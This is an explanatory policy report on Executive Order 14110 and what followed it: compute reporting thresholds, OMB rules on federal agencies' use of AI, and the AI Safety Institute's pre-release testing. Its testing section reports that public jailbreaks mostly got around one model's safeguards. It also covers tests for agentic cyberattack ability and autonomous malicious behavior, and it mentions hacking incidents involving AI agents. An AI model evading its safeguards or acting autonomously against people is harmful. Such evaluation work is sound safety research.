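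Companies also had reason to worry about the confidentiality of the information they would have to report. BIS called it "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. The Defense Production Act prohibits officials from publishing confidential business information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense. No court ruled on any of these arguments before President Trump revoked the order.

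### The September 2024 proposed rule

BIS first collected the information through a mandatory survey. On January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, it sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. On September 11, 2024, it proposed a regulation that would require the reports regularly.

Each quarter, a company would have to email BIS if it planned, within the next six months, to carry out a training run above the model threshold or acquire a cluster above the cluster threshold. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to follow-up questions. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that each quarter until it had done so seven times in a row.

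The rule would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, to organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. A Chinese company training a model in China would not have had to report. BIS also proposed some changes to the interim thresholds:

| | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
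| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | A separate survey |
| Clusters: computing power | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, not counting "sparsity" |
| Clusters: network speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Clusters: location | A single data center | No single-site condition |

Sparsity techniques let chips skip multiplications by zero, and chipmakers sometimes advertise speeds that assume their use. The proposal also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Removing the single-site condition would have made it harder for an owner to avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between neighboring buildings.

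BIS also proposed adding a fourth subject to the three that the order lists for developers' reports: any other information on the safety and reliability of the models or on risks to national security. The notice incorrectly says that the order mandated all four.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, all of them rich technology companies, and that they would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If there were 15, each would spend about 330 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time. That would cost far less than a cluster with 100,000 advanced chips.

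The public had until October 11, 2024 to comment, and some commenters wanted BIS to go further. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. He asked for fuller reporting on red-teaming and safety practices, and recommended a confidential channel for workers at AI companies to share information with the government and a registry to track large collections of chips.

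BIS never finished the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still lists it as proposed but not enacted. The executive order behind it lasted only four months after the proposed rule was published, so the January 2024 survey was the only formal collection of information under section 4.2(a) that BIS described.

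### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

The case for a compute threshold starts with scaling laws, the observation that a model's prediction errors fall at a predictable rate as developers increase its training compute, data and parameters. A model that makes fewer errors usually has more abilities, some of which are dangerous. People also use a capable model more widely, so its failures do more harm.

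Heim and Koessler also give practical reasons for basing the threshold on training compute. It is easy to calculate, and developers can estimate it before anyone can test the model's abilities. A company that cuts compute to stay below the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Sastry and colleagues add that large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity.

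Governments do not yet have a way to check the compute figures that companies report. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the American, European and British approaches all depended on figures from the companies. Cloud providers' billing records could help, but they do not cover companies that own their chips or spread their work among several providers.

The best-known objection to the threshold is that training methods keep improving. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much compute to reach the same level of ability. A model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2026, far below the threshold, and would be just as dangerous. The AI researcher Sara Hooker questioned compute thresholds partly because they might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler agree that better methods are a reason to lower a threshold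 over time, but they also see reasons to raise it. Researchers may find that models just above the threshold are fairly harmless, and cheaper computing may bring in small developers for whom the paperwork is a burden. Biden told the Commerce Department to update its conditions regularly, without specifying whether to raise or lower the threshold.

A second objection concerns compute that developers spend outside the main training run. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four techniques that can improve a model without taking it over a threshold:

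- Fine-tuning is further training on specially chosen data. They estimate that it raises a language model's performance by about 2% once it uses 14.4% as much compute as the original training, and the order does not say whether it counts.
- In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". Distillation and similar ways of reusing a model can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten.
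- Model expansion means enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it, which can save 20–76% of the compute.
- Developers can also spend more on inference, the computing a model does to answer a question. Using 100 to 1,000 times more than the most efficient amount can make up for about 100 times less training compute.

The last technique, using more computation at inference, poses the biggest problem for the order because the threshold counts only training computation. If the estimate of its effect is right, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26 on some tasks, provided its owner were willing to pay for long answers.

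Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the compute used in the main training run. They argue that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute, that many different companies fine-tune the same model, and that the scaling laws describe the main run. These are good reasons for a simple rule, but Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements after the main run can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. GPT-4 was trained with more than a fifth of the threshold amount, so by those estimates later improvements could have made it as capable as a less refined model above the threshold.

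The proposed BIS rule would have closed part of this gap by defining training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, with fine-tuning as a named example. But it still applied the threshold to a "training run", without specifying whether a company had to add up several runs on the same model. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning when it exceeds 15% of the original compute, and adjusting the totals for compute saved through reuse, expansion and inference. Those adjustments would make the threshold more accurate, but regulators would need estimates that researchers still dispute, and much of the appeal of a compute threshold is that it avoids such disputes.

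How much these errors matter depends on what a company above the threshold has to do. Heim and Koessler argue that compute should be a first filter for finding models that deserve closer study, and that tests of those models' abilities should usually determine which safety measures they need. The order used compute only as a first filter and had no second stage, so the developer of a harmless model above the threshold would spend a few hundred hours on paperwork. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold was the more serious error, since the government might hear nothing about it.

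### How many models exceed 10^26 operations

At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked the order. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, about 22 times as many as GPT-4. While the order was in force, companies may have had to report plans for models above the threshold, but no publicly known model had reached it.

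By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the European threshold of 10^25 operations, but it put only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 above 10^26. It labeled the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative, with a likely range that extended above and below 10^26. It projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 under more cautious assumptions, 80 under more aggressive ones) and more than 200 by 2030. These figures exclude unannounced models and count a model and its fine-tuned versions only once.

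Nobody outside the companies can give an exact number for December 2026. When a developer does not disclose its training details, Epoch AI often estimates compute from test scores, and those estimates are off by an average factor of 2.2. It does not use this method for reasoning models, which spend extra compute on each answer, and it gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of the most capable models increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts, while the compute behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The order would have given officials the figures that outsiders now have to estimate.

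If the projections are roughly right, BIS would by now be receiving reports on dozens of models instead of a few. It could handle that many, but within a few more years it would have to raise the threshold or hire many more people to read the reports.

### Revocation and what survived

The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order. President Trump repealed it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, in Executive Order 14148, which canceled dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda. AGORA now describes Executive Order 14110 as "defunct" in its record, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023).

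Some writers, such as Ansari, wrongly attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. The mistake is understandable because that order is entirely about AI and refers to the "revoked" Executive Order 14110. In it, Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his advisers to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and have the agencies suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. He also asked for an AI action plan within 180 days and gave OMB 60 days to revise its memoranda on agencies' use of AI.

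The revocation ended the reporting duty because BIS had not finished a regulation that could outlast the order. It did not automatically undo work that agencies had already completed. Companies could still use NIST's guidance on managing the risks of generative AI, for example. The AI Safety Institute was renamed but continued to operate.

The 10^26 threshold also remained in use after the order ended. A January 2025 BIS rule restricted exports of unpublished model weights trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. California's legislature put the number in a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, and again in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which he signed in September 2025. That act counts later fine-tuning toward the total, which avoids one of the order's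 ambiguities.

Trump's revocation of the order changed neither the Defense Production Act nor the older executive order that delegates the Act's survey power to the Commerce Department. A president could ask for reports on large models again under the same legal theory, and would face the same objections. Trump's own model-based order, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, covers models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold and does not use a compute threshold.

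## OMB memorandum M-24-10 and civilian agencies' use of AI

Executive Order 14110 set more than 100 requirements for federal agencies, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Many covered ordinary uses of AI, regardless of the model's size.

### Ordinary uses in Executive Order 14110

President Biden gave the Department of Housing and Urban Development 180 days to explain how existing law applies to software that screens tenants and to algorithms that choose who sees housing ads. The Labor Department had a year to write guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they hire with AI. Biden asked for a program to record clinical errors that AI causes. The attorney general had a year to report on AI in criminal justice, including sentencing, parole, crime forecasting and forensic analysis. Biden also called for a plan on how state and local governments use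 algorithms to run public benefits.

These provisions called for guidance and reports, mostly about laws that already applied, and put no new legal duties on landlords, employers or hospitals. Biden could go further with the government's own AI. He gave OMB 150 days to tell agencies how to manage it, and OMB issued memorandum M-24-10 on the deadline, March 28, 2024.

### Whom M-24-10 covered

In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, OMB director Young (2024) set rules for AI that agencies build, buy or use. The rules covered the independent regulatory agencies, which Biden's order had left out, but not AI in national security systems, for which the White House published a separate framework in October 2024. Intelligence agencies were also exempt from the risk rules for their other systems, and the Defense Department could publish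 totals without listing each use.

The memorandum bound agencies but gave the public no right to sue. It rested on two statutes as well as Biden's order: the AI in Government Act of 2020, which required OMB to issue such a memorandum, and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which requires yearly inventories of agencies' AI uses. Those statutes are a large part of why much of the system outlasted the order.

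Each agency had 60 days to name a chief AI officer. Large agencies also needed a governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary, that met at least twice a year. At least 57 agencies had chief AI officers by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The same officer was to promote AI, manage its risks and decide when to waive the rules, and these duties can conflict.

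Agencies already had to publish inventories of their AI uses. From 2024, they also had to mark the risky ones and explain how they were managing the risks.

### Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI

M-24-10 defined two categories of risky use. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output served as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. It was "safety-impacting" if its output produced an action or served as a principal basis for a decision that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

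An agency might argue that its system fell outside these definitions, so Young added a 28-entry list of purposes she presumed to be risky. They include controlling electrical grids, screening job applicants, predicting crime and detecting benefits fraud. A chief AI officer could overrule the presumption only after a written risk assessment of the particular system, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days.

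For either category, an agency had to follow a set of "minimum practices":

- assess the AI's purpose, benefits, risks and data,
- test it in conditions close to real use,
- have someone who did not develop it review the results,
- monitor it and have people review it at least once a year,
- reduce new risks as they appear, or stop using the AI,
- train its operators and decide which actions need extra human oversight,
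- describe it to the public in plain language.

An agency using rights-impacting AI also had to look for significant differences in performance between demographic groups and reduce those that led to discrimination. It had to consult affected communities, tell people when AI led to a decision against them, and, where practicable, offer human review and a way to opt out of the AI.

Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to adopt the practices or stop using the AI. OMB could extend the deadline for a particular use once, by up to a year. A chief AI officer could also waive a practice after finding in writing that it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Waivers had no end date, but the officer had to recertify them every year and the agency had to publish a summary of each one.

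### One decision, two kinds of model

Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to flag claims that look fraudulent, and stops payment on a flagged claim unless a caseworker objects. One office uses a narrow model with 200 parameters, which the agency trained on past claims that investigators marked honest or fraudulent. Another office pastes each claim into a general-purpose chatbot with hundreds of billions of parameters and asks whether the claim looks fraudulent.

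M-24-10 imposed the same duties on both offices. Its list of purposes presumed to be rights-impacting includes detecting fraud against government services, and in both offices the flag is a principal basis for stopping someone's payments. The 200-parameter model was covered despite its size, because Young specified that no system is "too simple to qualify as covered AI", and the chatbot's size added no duties. If either system wrongly flagged 2% of younger claimants and 6% of older ones, the agency would have to investigate the gap, and stop using the system if it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. Claimants who lost payments would be entitled to a notice and a way to contact the agency.

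Neither office would have to let claimants opt out, because M-24-10 exempts AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud. The exemption would not cover the chatbot if caseworkers also asked it whether people were eligible for benefits. For that use, the agency would need to offer a human alternative where practicable.

The type of model affects how hard it is to comply. The agency has the training data for its own model but probably cannot see the chatbot's. Young let agencies rely on a vendor's description of the data if they could not obtain it. She also let them test a closed model by sending it queries. A vendor may also update a chatbot after the agency has tested it, and the agency would have to review it again if the update changed its effect on claimants.

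If the developer of an agency's chatbot had trained it with more than 10^26 operations, Executive Order 14110 would have required the developer to report to the Commerce Department, but the agency's duties under M-24-10 would have stayed the same. The agency would have had fewer duties if staff had used the chatbot only to edit the wording of a newsletter, because none of the memorandum's minimum practices would have applied.

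The scope of M-24-10 depended on the type of technology in one respect, because it excluded software that only follows rules written by people. A program that stopped payment on every claim above $5,000 would fall outside the memorandum, even if it did as much harm as an AI system.

### Generative AI

Agencies faced few binding rules specific to generative AI. Biden had discouraged them from banning it outright, and Young told them to look for beneficial uses and set up adequate safeguards. She also encouraged agencies buying generative AI to add contract terms, "particularly for dual-use foundation models", the legal category from Biden's order. These terms included proper testing, red-teaming results, and labels on AI-generated content where feasible. This nonbinding recommendation was the clearest link between the order's new category of models and the rules on how agencies used AI.

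OMB turned some of the buying advice into requirements in a companion memorandum, M-24-18, announced in October 2024. Agencies had to protect government data, avoid depending on a single supplier, and get enough information from vendors to carry out the minimum practices. The memorandum applied to new solicitations starting March 23, 2025, eleven days before OMB replaced it.

NIST published its Generative AI Profile, a voluntary companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, on July 26, 2024. The Profile identifies 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests more than 200 actions for dealing with them, arranged under the framework's four functions. Some risks come from what a model can do, such as giving people information that helps them make a chemical or biological weapon. Others depend much more on the setting, such as "confabulation", when a model confidently states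 something false, and people's tendency to trust a system too much. These two would matter most to the benefits agency, whose caseworkers might accept an invented reason for suspecting a claimant.

The Profile covers both uses and models, but it has no size threshold and no penalty for ignoring it. It survived the repeal of Biden's order, although the Trump administration told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the parent framework. The Profile covers closely related subjects, including bias, information integrity and environmental impacts.

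### Compliance by the end of 2024

In December 2023, after reviewing 23 civilian agencies, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including that 15 of them correct or complete their AI inventories. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that reported AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, while generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282.

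Many of the riskiest systems were not ready for the December 2024 deadline. OMB granted one-year extensions for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. Agencies had trouble with independent evaluations, impact assessments and reducing new risks. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses in the final 2024 inventory, so the extensions were equal to nearly 60% of that number. The memorandum produced the first public list of risky systems, but the memorandum itself lasted only four months after the deadline.

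### The April 2025 replacements

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) replaced M-24-10 on April 3, 2025, after President Trump instructed OMB to revise its memoranda on AI. The new memorandum put much more emphasis on adopting AI quickly and buying American products. It kept agencies' chief AI officers, governance boards and AI inventories, the exclusion of national security systems, the rule that agencies must stop using non-compliant AI, and most of the general minimum practices.

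| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risky uses | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | A single category, "high-impact" AI |
| Presumed risky | 28 entries | 15 entries, with none for elections, education, emotion detection or child protection |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024, with extensions of up to a year | April 3, 2026 |
| Exempting a use on the list | The chief AI officer decides and reports to OMB | An agency official decides and notifies the chief AI officer |
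| Discrimination | Measure differences between groups and reduce harmful ones | Describe data on protected groups and plan to reduce expected harms |
| People affected | Notice of adverse decisions, human review, opt-out | Human review and appeal |
| Public input | Consult affected communities | Offer a way to send feedback |
| Pilots in real conditions | Covered | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |

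The benefits agency's two systems would still be presumed high-impact, whatever their size. But the agency would no longer have to notify claimants that AI had contributed to a decision against them. That makes the remaining right of appeal harder to use, because claimants who do not know that a model flagged their claim have little reason to question the model.

Vought also gave agencies 270 days to write a policy on acceptable use of generative AI. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, replaced M-24-18. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that M-25-22 tells agencies to decide early in a purchase whether a system is likely to have high-impact uses.

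For the 2025 AI inventories, the Office of Management and Budget let agencies certify that they use common commercial AI products, such as chatbots, instead of describing each use. Agencies still had to list any high-impact use individually.

### The "principal basis" test

Critics of M-25-21 have focused on the requirement that AI be "a principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called it "extremely narrow as a definition" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that when AI output informs a person, it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for the decision. She thought it would be easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision-making process.

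Young had already used the phrase "principal basis" in both of her definitions, but her list of presumed uses had a wider test, covering AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Vought applied the "principal basis" test to the list as well, so an agency can argue that a fraud flag was only one factor and that the presumption never applied.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, tried to clarify the test in August 2026. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, OPM generally does not consider AI that summarizes résumés to be high-impact if the deciding official independently reviews the applicant's record, but it does if the official simply approves the AI's output. This distinction is sensible, but it depends on how carefully officials read each file, which an inventory does not show. Under the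 same rule, the benefits agency's chatbot would be high-impact in an office where caseworkers accept its flags and possibly not in one where they investigate each claim themselves.

### Inventories and the April 2026 deadline

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, a 105% increase from 1,757, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The lower figure is from an early 2024 count that lacked several departments' inventories. The increase is 69% when measured from the later total of 2,133 given in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. Part of the increase also comes from a change in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research and development.

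High-impact uses rose to 445, but their share of the inventory fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 175 of those previously marked rights- or safety-impacting, or 85%, were now labeled high-impact. Agencies had downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and more than half of the explanations relied on the "principal basis" test. Another eight uses were upgraded to high-impact. The new category therefore changed little for most existing systems, but the exceptions included some sensitive ones.

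Brookings also found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on managing risk. Agencies had begun publishing these inventories in January 2026, before the April deadline. A blank entry does not prove that an agency skipped the work, but later checks suggest that slow paperwork does not fully explain the missing information.

FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the AI risk management deadline (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in its entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others out of deployment. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the requirements. A few agencies appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

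The Department of Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses of AI, had left risk information out of some inventory entries and did not post an updated inventory until July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, the department's border agency also downgraded an identity app for travelers without giving a reason and deleted the risk information it had published earlier.

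The Agriculture Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that the department had not put the minimum practices in place by the deadline and that 73 of the 82 AI uses it had listed lacked the required security authorization, according to MeriTalk's *USDA AI Systems Lack Key Cybersecurity Controls, OIG Finds*. The department had relied on staff to report their own AI uses, so nobody could verify that the list was complete.

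The Treasury's tax watchdog examined five high-impact systems that help the Internal Revenue Service select its workload, a use close to fraud detection. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that two had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data-quality tests, although staff said they had checked the data. Five systems are too few to represent the government, but they show that an agency can do a check without being able to prove it. The IRS agreed to finish the missing assessments by November 2026.

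The Small Business Administration did not publish its first AI use case inventory until March 2026. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* notes that the agency had used machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans since at least 2021.

### Later changes

OMB's next memorandum on AI, M-26-04 of December 11, 2025, concerns large language models. It carries out Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI", which requires agencies to buy only models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Kraus, writing for the legal site Lawfare, explains that the memorandum applies to all new orders for these models, exempts national security systems and expires after two years. Agencies had to update their buying policies by March 11, 2026. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) exempts free open-source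 models, though agencies should check them before use.

M-26-04 is closer to a model-based rule than M-24-10 or M-25-21 because it applies to a type of model however an agency plans to use it. But it regulates the slant and accuracy of answers, not dangerous capabilities, and makes no distinction between frontier and small models. None of the later memoranda on OMB's list, which runs through June 24, 2026, has AI in its title, and M-25-21 remains the main guidance on agencies' use of AI.

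Departments can add their own limits and loosen them. Homeland Security prohibits its staff from relying solely on AI output for arrests, searches or denials of benefits. It revised its January 2025 directive on AI to let its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions, as long as the exception is consistent with the law and government-wide policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

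## The AI Safety Institute and government testing of frontier models

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report how their largest models had performed in safety tests, but the government had few people who could run such tests. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a small office within NIST, to build that ability. Vice President Harris announced it in London on November 1, 2023, two days after President Biden signed the order, as an international AI safety summit opened in Britain.

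### How the institute began

Biden's order gave NIST several testing tasks but did not mention an institute. The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute to carry them out, although MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* credits the order with creating it. Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute in 2024 but did not write its powers into law. The institute did not depend on the order, so it survived when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Because no statute set out its powers, a later Commerce secretary was able to rename and redirect it by announcement.

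NIST held a public workshop that November to plan the institute's work. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, recalls asking there that every working group address problems such as bias and discrimination, instead of leaving them to one group on society and technology. NIST did not adopt the idea and later turned that group into one on safety and security. The institute worked with more than 200 partners, including universities, companies and allied governments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

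The institute's staffing also suggested a focus on testing models for dangerous abilities. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named its leadership team in April 2024 (Cooper, 2024, *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*). Paul Christiano became head of AI safety, in charge of evaluating models for national security risks. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, became senior adviser.

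### Guidance on misuse

Biden had given NIST 270 days to write guidance for developers of dual-use foundation models. The institute met the deadline on July 26, 2024 with a draft numbered NIST AI 800-1. It deals with deliberate misuse, such as using a model to build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and sets seven objectives for developers:

1. anticipate how people might misuse a planned model,
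2. plan how to manage that risk,
3. protect the model from theft,
4. measure the risk of misuse,
5. release the model only once the risk is under control,
6. watch for misuse after release and respond to it,
7. publish information about how they manage the risk.

Before training, a developer estimates what the planned model will be able to do, partly by looking at similar existing models, and decides how much risk it would accept. If it could not protect a model with those abilities from theft, it should improve its security before building one. Once the model is finished, the developer tests it, including by red-teaming, and compares the results with the limits it set earlier. Writing down those limits first makes it harder for the developer to explain away a bad result just before a launch.

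The second draft, published on January 15, 2025, added appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, and covered models whose weights anyone can download. It also gave more emphasis to marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with search engines, textbooks or other models. For example, if ten public models can explain how a well-known software flaw works, an eleventh that can do the same adds little risk.

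NIST AI 800-1 described good safety practices that Biden's order did not include. Following it was voluntary, and its drafts left each developer to decide how much risk was acceptable.

### Access to unreleased models

On August 29, 2024, the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies also agreed to do joint research on evaluating and reducing risks.

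Government scientists could now question a company's model directly and try to break its safeguards, whereas the reporting rule only gave the government the company's account of its own tests. The Congressional Research Service points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the two agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier AI company. Google and Meta, for example, had not signed one.

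### The first two pre-release tests

The institute and Britain's AI Safety Institute jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, each before its release. They published their report on Claude on November 19, 2024, four weeks after its release, and their report on o1 on December 18, about two weeks after that model came out.

Both reports cover biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and the Claude report also covers safeguards. In each area, the testers gave the new model the same tasks as several older models, which they called reference models. This comparison shows whether the new model goes beyond what people can already use, which is roughly what assessing marginal risk requires. It does not show how dangerous the older models are.

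For cyberattacks, the American institute used 40 public "capture the flag" challenges. In each one, the testers hide a piece of text in a system with a security flaw, and the model must exploit the flaw to find it. The model works as an agent, which means it can run commands, read the results and try again. Some of the main results were:

| Test | Model | Score | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
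| American cyber test, 40 public challenges | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% | 35% |
| The same | o1 | 45% | 35% |
| British cyber test, apprentice-level challenges | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 29% |
| American test of improving machine-learning models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 48% |
| British software engineering test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66% | 64% |

In the fourth test, a score of 0% means that the AI made no improvement and 100% matches the best result by people.

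Each of the 40 cyber challenges is worth 2.5 percentage points, so Claude trailed the best reference model by a single challenge, which means little. o1 solved every challenge that any reference model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none had. This is better evidence of a real advance than the ten-point gap alone, although 40 challenges are still a small sample. Solutions to public challenges may also have been in a model's training data.

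In biology, the American testers asked Claude to do tasks from laboratory research. It generally did worse than human experts, but with access to specialized software it beat them at manipulating DNA and protein sequences. That skill is useful for both medicine and weapons, and the test did not measure whether the model would help an amateur make a pathogen.

In the safeguard test, the American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks, which in most cases got around Claude's built-in safeguards. Other companies' models had similar weaknesses. The test did not measure protections that a company can add outside the model, such as software that screens requests.

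The institutes called their findings preliminary. They had limited time and resources, and with more of either they might have reached different conclusions. They did not judge in either report whether a model was safe enough to release, and the US institute had no pass mark to apply. They published the results only after the models were available to the public. Still, two governments had tested leading models before release and published numbers that other researchers could check, at least where the test challenges were public.

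### Section 3.3 of the October 2024 memorandum

The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which Biden signed on October 24, 2024, set AI policy for the military and intelligence agencies. Section 3.3 also made the institute the government's main contact for companies that wanted their frontier models tested. The institute was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests before and after release, while other agencies ran classified ones.

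| Who tests | Subject | Kind of test | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous behavior | Unclassified | At least two frontier models within 180 days |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Offensive cyber abilities | Classified | Ability to test within 120 days |
| Energy Department | Nuclear and radiological risks | Classified and unclassified | Ability to test within 120 days, first evaluations within 180 |
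| Energy and Homeland Security departments, with the institute | Chemical and biological threats | Classified | Plan for future tests within 210 days |

The institute had to test the two models for abilities that might threaten national security. Biden's list covered weapons, cyberattacks, malicious behavior that a model carries out on its own, and the ability to automate the creation of other dangerous models. Testers were to report any risks, and ways to reduce them, to the president's national security adviser and the developer before release. Where appropriate, the institute's voluntary tests were also to cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression.

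Tests are split into classified and unclassified ones because a realistic test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires secret questions and answers. The Energy Department already guards such information and employs people cleared to see it. Biden wanted its testers to try a model as the company supplied it and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning that might bring out hidden abilities. They were to finish the first evaluations within 30 days of receiving a model at the right level of classification. The NSA, the country's signals intelligence agency, was to measure how much misuse of a model could speed up cyberattacks.

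Agencies had to send their test results to the institute within 30 days, subject to rules on secret information. The institute also had to propose benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and report the test findings to the president at least once a year. Military and intelligence agencies, rather than the institute, evaluated the models they wanted to use.

The requirement to test two models was modest, because the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Biden signed the memorandum and finished testing o1 less than two months after he signed it. All the deadlines in the table fell after Trump took office, and the 180-day deadline was April 22, 2025.

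### Testing by consent

The institute could test an unreleased model only if the company agreed. The memorandum's target of testing two models was also "subject to private sector cooperation". If testers found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and might recommend changes. It could not order the changes, delay the release or fine a company that ignored its recommendations.

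Voluntary testing has advantages for a new office. Companies may share more with scientists who cannot punish them, including versions of a model without safeguards, which are the most useful for measuring dangerous abilities. The institute was also still learning how to test, and its testers called their results preliminary, so a legal power to block releases would have been hard to use fairly.

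Voluntary testing works worst for dangerous models with tight launch dates, because their developers have the most reason to refuse a test or to hand over the model too late for the results to change anything. Biden's policies included a legal duty to report, but taking part in government testing was voluntary.

### The change to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025. He complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. The center stayed in NIST and would still make voluntary agreements with companies and lead unclassified tests. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded that its primary role was "more or less the same".

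The center's subjects changed more than its methods. Lutnick's new list of tasks gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of "demonstrable risks". Biden's memorandum had named those three along with model autonomy and risks to civil rights. Lutnick's list omits the last two, although the words "such as" leave room for other risks. Dropping autonomy as a named subject looks worse in hindsight, given the 2026 hacking incidents that involved AI agents.

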